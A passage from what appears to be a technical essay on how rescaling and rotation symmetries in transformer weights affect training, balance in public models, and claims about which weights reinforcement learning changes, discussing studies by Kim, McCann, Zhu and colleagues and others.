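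As in the sharp-minima example, weight decay pushes the weights towards balance, because rescaled pairs of matrices have the smallest sum of squared weights when their norms are equal. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a corresponding result for tensor networks, in which minimum norm and balance are equivalent. If we add the penalty (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the two-weight loss, θ₁² − θ₂² shrinks exponentially at rate 2λ under gradient flow.

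Kim seems to contradict this in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, saying that weight decay does not restore balance because it shrinks both matrices by the same factor. That is true of the decay step alone, but alternating decay with recovery moves the weights towards balance. Suppose decay shrinks weights of (2, 0.5) by 10%, to (1.8, 0.45). Their ratio is still 4, but their product has dropped from 1 to 0.81, and reducing the loss brings it back to 1. Gradient flow does so at about (1.83, 0.55), which lowers the ratio to 3.34. Adam's equal steps lead to about (1.88, 0.53), a ratio of 3.54.

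Training can take many steps to select one set of weights among equivalents. In one of Kim's experiments, a function-preserving edit before training changed the ratio of query to key norms in the last of 12 layers by a factor of about 81. After 12,000 steps of AdamW with weight decay, the largest ratio in the model was still about 14. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of weight decay from that of Adam's steps.

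### How balanced finished models are

Kim measured the imbalance in public models that nobody had deliberately rescaled. In the table, the norm ratio is the larger norm of a pair divided by the smaller, and the balancing factor is the square root of that ratio. Each row gives the most unbalanced pair.

| Model | Pair | Norm ratio | Balancing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight text and image models | Attention pairs | 1.43 | 1.19 |
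| GPT-2 small | Query and key | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2 small | Value and output | 2.54 | 1.59 |
| Pythia 410M | Query and key | 6.42 | 2.53 |
| Pythia 1B | Query and key | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The first row repeats the range of 0.837 to 1.077 from Kim's gradient audit, and it supports the defender. But in that audit, even factors between 0.5 and 2 changed some of the heads chosen, and the query and key norms of Pythia 410M differ by more than a factor of 2. Those norms started within 0.3% of each other and drifted apart in the deep layers during training, while those of the larger Pythia 1B stayed close.

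The Pythia figures describe whole layers, so they don't show how much the heads within a layer differ. Natural imbalance seems to do little harm. In Kim's main experiment, with a model of 101 million weights, rebalancing an unedited network every 100 steps changed the final perplexity only from 22.88 to 22.91.

If training always ended exactly at balance, a raw gradient norm would equal the gradient norm after balancing, which rescaling cannot change. The reply therefore holds for scale-dependent scores in models that are close to balanced. But a researcher can balance the weights first, with one multiplication per matrix, instead of assuming that training balanced them.

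### Which rotation a run ends up with

Rotations have no similar default. If we rotate a head's initial value coordinates and undo the rotation in its output matrix, the whole path of gradient flow rotates in the same way. Initial weights usually come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so every rotation is equally likely, and a different random seed gives a different one.

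Adam breaks this symmetry because its steps depend on the basis, as they do in ROME's search for a target value. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this may explain preferred axes in the residual stream, which are individual coordinates that stand out from the rest even though the architecture gives most coordinates no special role. If the explanation is right, the training algorithm makes some coordinates meaningful in a particular model, and the defender's reply would apply to more than scale.

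*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy to represent its activity as a combination of a few learned directions, then applied it to another copy. It reconstructed the second copy's activity less accurately than always predicting the mean would have. McCann then used one batch of activity to fit a single rotation between the two copies' residual streams. With that rotation, the reconstruction score came within 0.025 of the original copy's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

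Two tests led McCann to conclude that the rotations are uniformly random. The first measures the distance between the fitted matrix R and the identity, which is

√(2d − 2 · trace(R)) for d coordinates.

Neither test has much power to distinguish a random rotation of Pythia-70m's 512 coordinates from a random reordering of them. In the first test, a random rotation has a trace near zero, so the distance should be about 32, and the measured value agreed to within 0.1%. But a random reordering has an average trace of 1, which gives a distance of about 31.97. The second test compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, but a random reordering also has eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

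This matters for preferred axes because if the copies differed mainly in the order and signs of their axes, each coordinate would have a counterpart in the other copies where a claim about it could be tested. If they differ by a general rotation, only directions have counterparts. The entries of R would help distinguish these cases, since a reordering has one large entry in each row, while a typical rotation has many smaller ones. In either case, a claim about "coordinate 88" does not carry over unchanged to another seed.

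### Removing the freedom by design

Developers can also change the architecture or the training method so that fewer equivalent weights exist. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) uses a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Each of its 144 heads has one 64-dimensional space for queries and keys and another for values. Each space has 64 · 63/2 = 2,016 independent rotations, so the heads have 580,608 in all.

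To break these symmetries, they added random biases to the queries and values. The biases change from batch to batch and training never adjusts them. With a query bias b, the score between a query q and a key k becomes

(q + b)·k = q·k + b·k.

Rotating q and k together preserves q·k but changes b·k unless b rotates too. The b·k term also gives one direction in the head a definite meaning, because keys that point along the average bias attract more attention whatever the query is. Silverstein and colleagues found that heads amplified meaningful classes of tokens this way. Adding the bias also improved training with algorithms that need less memory than Adam, especially Energy Conserving Descent.

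Fixing one direction in a head's query–key space removes only part of the freedom to rotate that space. Of the 2,016 independent rotations, 1,953 leave the direction in place and can still mix the other 63 coordinates.

Weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to be zero, restrict rotations more severely. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1) has two nonzero entries, but a 45-degree rotation of its inputs gives it four. A rotated network that exceeds the limit on nonzero weights is no longer an allowed alternative. Rescaling keeps zero weights at zero, however, so sparsity does not restrict the scale of paired weights. Weight decay, by contrast, favours a particular scale but penalizes all rotations equally.

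Both methods make claims about individual coordinates more definite in the networks they produce, but they don't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Equivalent models learn differently

Which of the equivalent sets of weights a trained model has also affects its further training. Rescaling a matrix by c makes its gradient c times smaller. To keep the rescaled network equivalent to the original, the training algorithm would have to respond to this smaller gradient with an update c times larger.

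Kim proved that no standard algorithm does this. Gradient descent makes smaller updates when the gradients are smaller, while Adam and Lion make updates of about the same size regardless. The proof covers algorithms that update each matrix using only its own gradients, with the same learning rate in both networks. An algorithm that uses both matrices of a pair could avoid the problem.

The loss (ab)²/2, which Kim also uses, illustrates the effect. The table gives the product ab after one step with a learning rate of 0.01 from the equivalent points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

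| Algorithm | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.980 | 0 |
| Adam | 0.980 | 0.899 |

Kim tested this on a language model with 123.8 million weights. For each of seven random seeds, he trained the model for 10,000 steps, discarded Adam's running averages of past gradients, and made several copies. In some copies he rescaled the paired matrices by factors that grew exponentially with depth, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.00008. After another 5,000 steps, the rescaled copies had an average perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the copies he had not rescaled. Copies that he rescaled and then regularly rebalanced reached 20.85.

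The edit was far larger than any imbalance in the public models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary training. Discarding the running averages may also have contributed to the gap. In a smaller model, the same kind of edit raised perplexity by 0.277 when Kim discarded the averages and by 0.058 when he kept and converted them, though the learning-rate schedules also differed between the two tests.

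In an experiment closer to normal conditions, Kim fine-tuned the released version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and a balanced version of the same model. After 200 updates on the same text, their most likely next tokens differed at 0.65% of positions. When he divided the query matrices by 8 and multiplied the key matrices by 8 before fine-tuning, the difference from the balanced version was 7.3%. Both figures come from a single run. They suggest that the natural imbalance of a released model has a small but measurable effect on what it learns next.

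### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Some researchers have treated the location of weight changes as evidence of how a model acquires a skill. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. In the models they examined, this training left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for training on worked examples.

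They then compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets of weights that training had changed. In the query matrix of the 13th layer, the average overlap was 0.580, compared with 0.430 for random sets of the same sizes. The other matrices in that layer gave similar results.

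The overlap is consistently but moderately above chance. A random overlap of 0.43 implies that each run changed about 60% of the query weights. An overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, compared with 60% by chance.

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from storing the weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.00006 near 0.01 to about 0.008 near 1. An update of 0.0001 therefore changes a stored weight of 0.01 but is lost to rounding when added to a weight of 1. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate largely removed the sparsity. They argue that limited precision reveals an underlying bias but doesn't create it, since the training software keeps its running averages in a more precise format.

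Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the measurements on an 8-billion-weight model. Of the weights that reinforcement learning changed, 73% were among the smallest 30% in the starting model. Given how many weights changed overall, roughly two thirds of the small weights changed but only about a tenth of the others. The changed weights are thus mostly small ones, and rescaling can change a weight's size. If we multiply a weight of 0.01 by 100 and divide its partner by 100, Adam still computes an update of about the same size, but that update is now too small to change the stored number.

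Two models can also change the same weights without learning the same thing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, at two model sizes. Layer by layer, the updates were almost perpendicular. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, are perpendicular even though they change the same two weights. Merging two such models by averaging or other standard methods made them worse at mathematics problems, while the same methods improved models trained on worked examples.

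The locations still help predict training. Zhu and colleagues used only the starting weights to choose about 70% of the weights to update, favouring small ones and avoiding the largest entries of a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Reinforcement learning on just these weights closely followed the course of full training and reached comparable accuracy. Training only the weights that the low-rank approximation marked as most important progressed slowest.

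### What the rotation test shows

Zhu and colleagues also tested what determines which weights reinforcement learning changes. In a 4-billion-weight model, they rotated the value coordinates of the attention heads in layer 25 and undid the rotation in the output matrix. In layer 20 they did the same and also reordered the heads. Neither edit changed the model's function. They then trained the edited model with reinforcement learning and compared the changed weights with those from a run on the unedited model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two edited layers and stayed high in the others. They took this as strong causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights influences where the updates occur.

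The result for layer 20 is hard to interpret. If head 3 has moved to position 7, the same updates to the same head appear in a different part of the matrix. Reordering can therefore lower the overlap even if training itself is unchanged. Moving each head's mask back to its original position would remove this effect, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing so in their description of the test.

Layer 25 doesn't have that problem, because its heads stayed in order. But rotation also changes which weights an update modifies, without changing the update's effect. If training changes two value coordinates by (0.01, 0), the equivalent update after a 45-degree rotation is about (0.007, 0.007), so one changed weight becomes two. Rotation also mixes large weights with small ones, which changes which updates survive rounding. The overlap could therefore have fallen to chance even if reinforcement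 learning had changed the function in exactly the same way.

We could separate the two explanations by comparing the change in the product OV across runs, since a rotation inside the head doesn't affect that product. If the change were as similar across runs as it was without the rotation, the rotation would have altered only how the weights represent the update. If it were less similar, the rotation would have changed training itself, as Kim's theorem leads us to expect for Adam. The existing test shows that the positions of changed weights depend on the coordinates, but not that the rotation removed a preference in what the model learns.

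### Which claims the reply rescues

The defender's reply is enough for claims about a particular weight file and its history, such as "reinforcement learning changed these weights", which the invariance test never covered. It is also enough for predictions about the next update if the claim specifies the training algorithm, its settings and the number format. Without these details, "these are the weights that will learn" is incomplete, because Adam and gradient descent compute different updates from the same gradient.

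Claims about a training recipe need evidence from several runs. The overlap across five runs supports the claim that reinforcement learning from one starting model tends to change certain stored weights. It doesn't show that the same positions would matter in a model pretrained from another seed, whose internal axes may be rotated differently.

The reply doesn't show that the function itself requires those weights. The rotated layer 25 gave the same answers as the original before reinforcement learning began, but training then changed a different set of weights in each. A regular training procedure can explain why a skill usually appears in certain coordinates, just as a factory's wiring standard can explain why a certain wire is usually red. The colour could help us find the wire in that factory's products, but we would still have to cut the wire to learn what it does.
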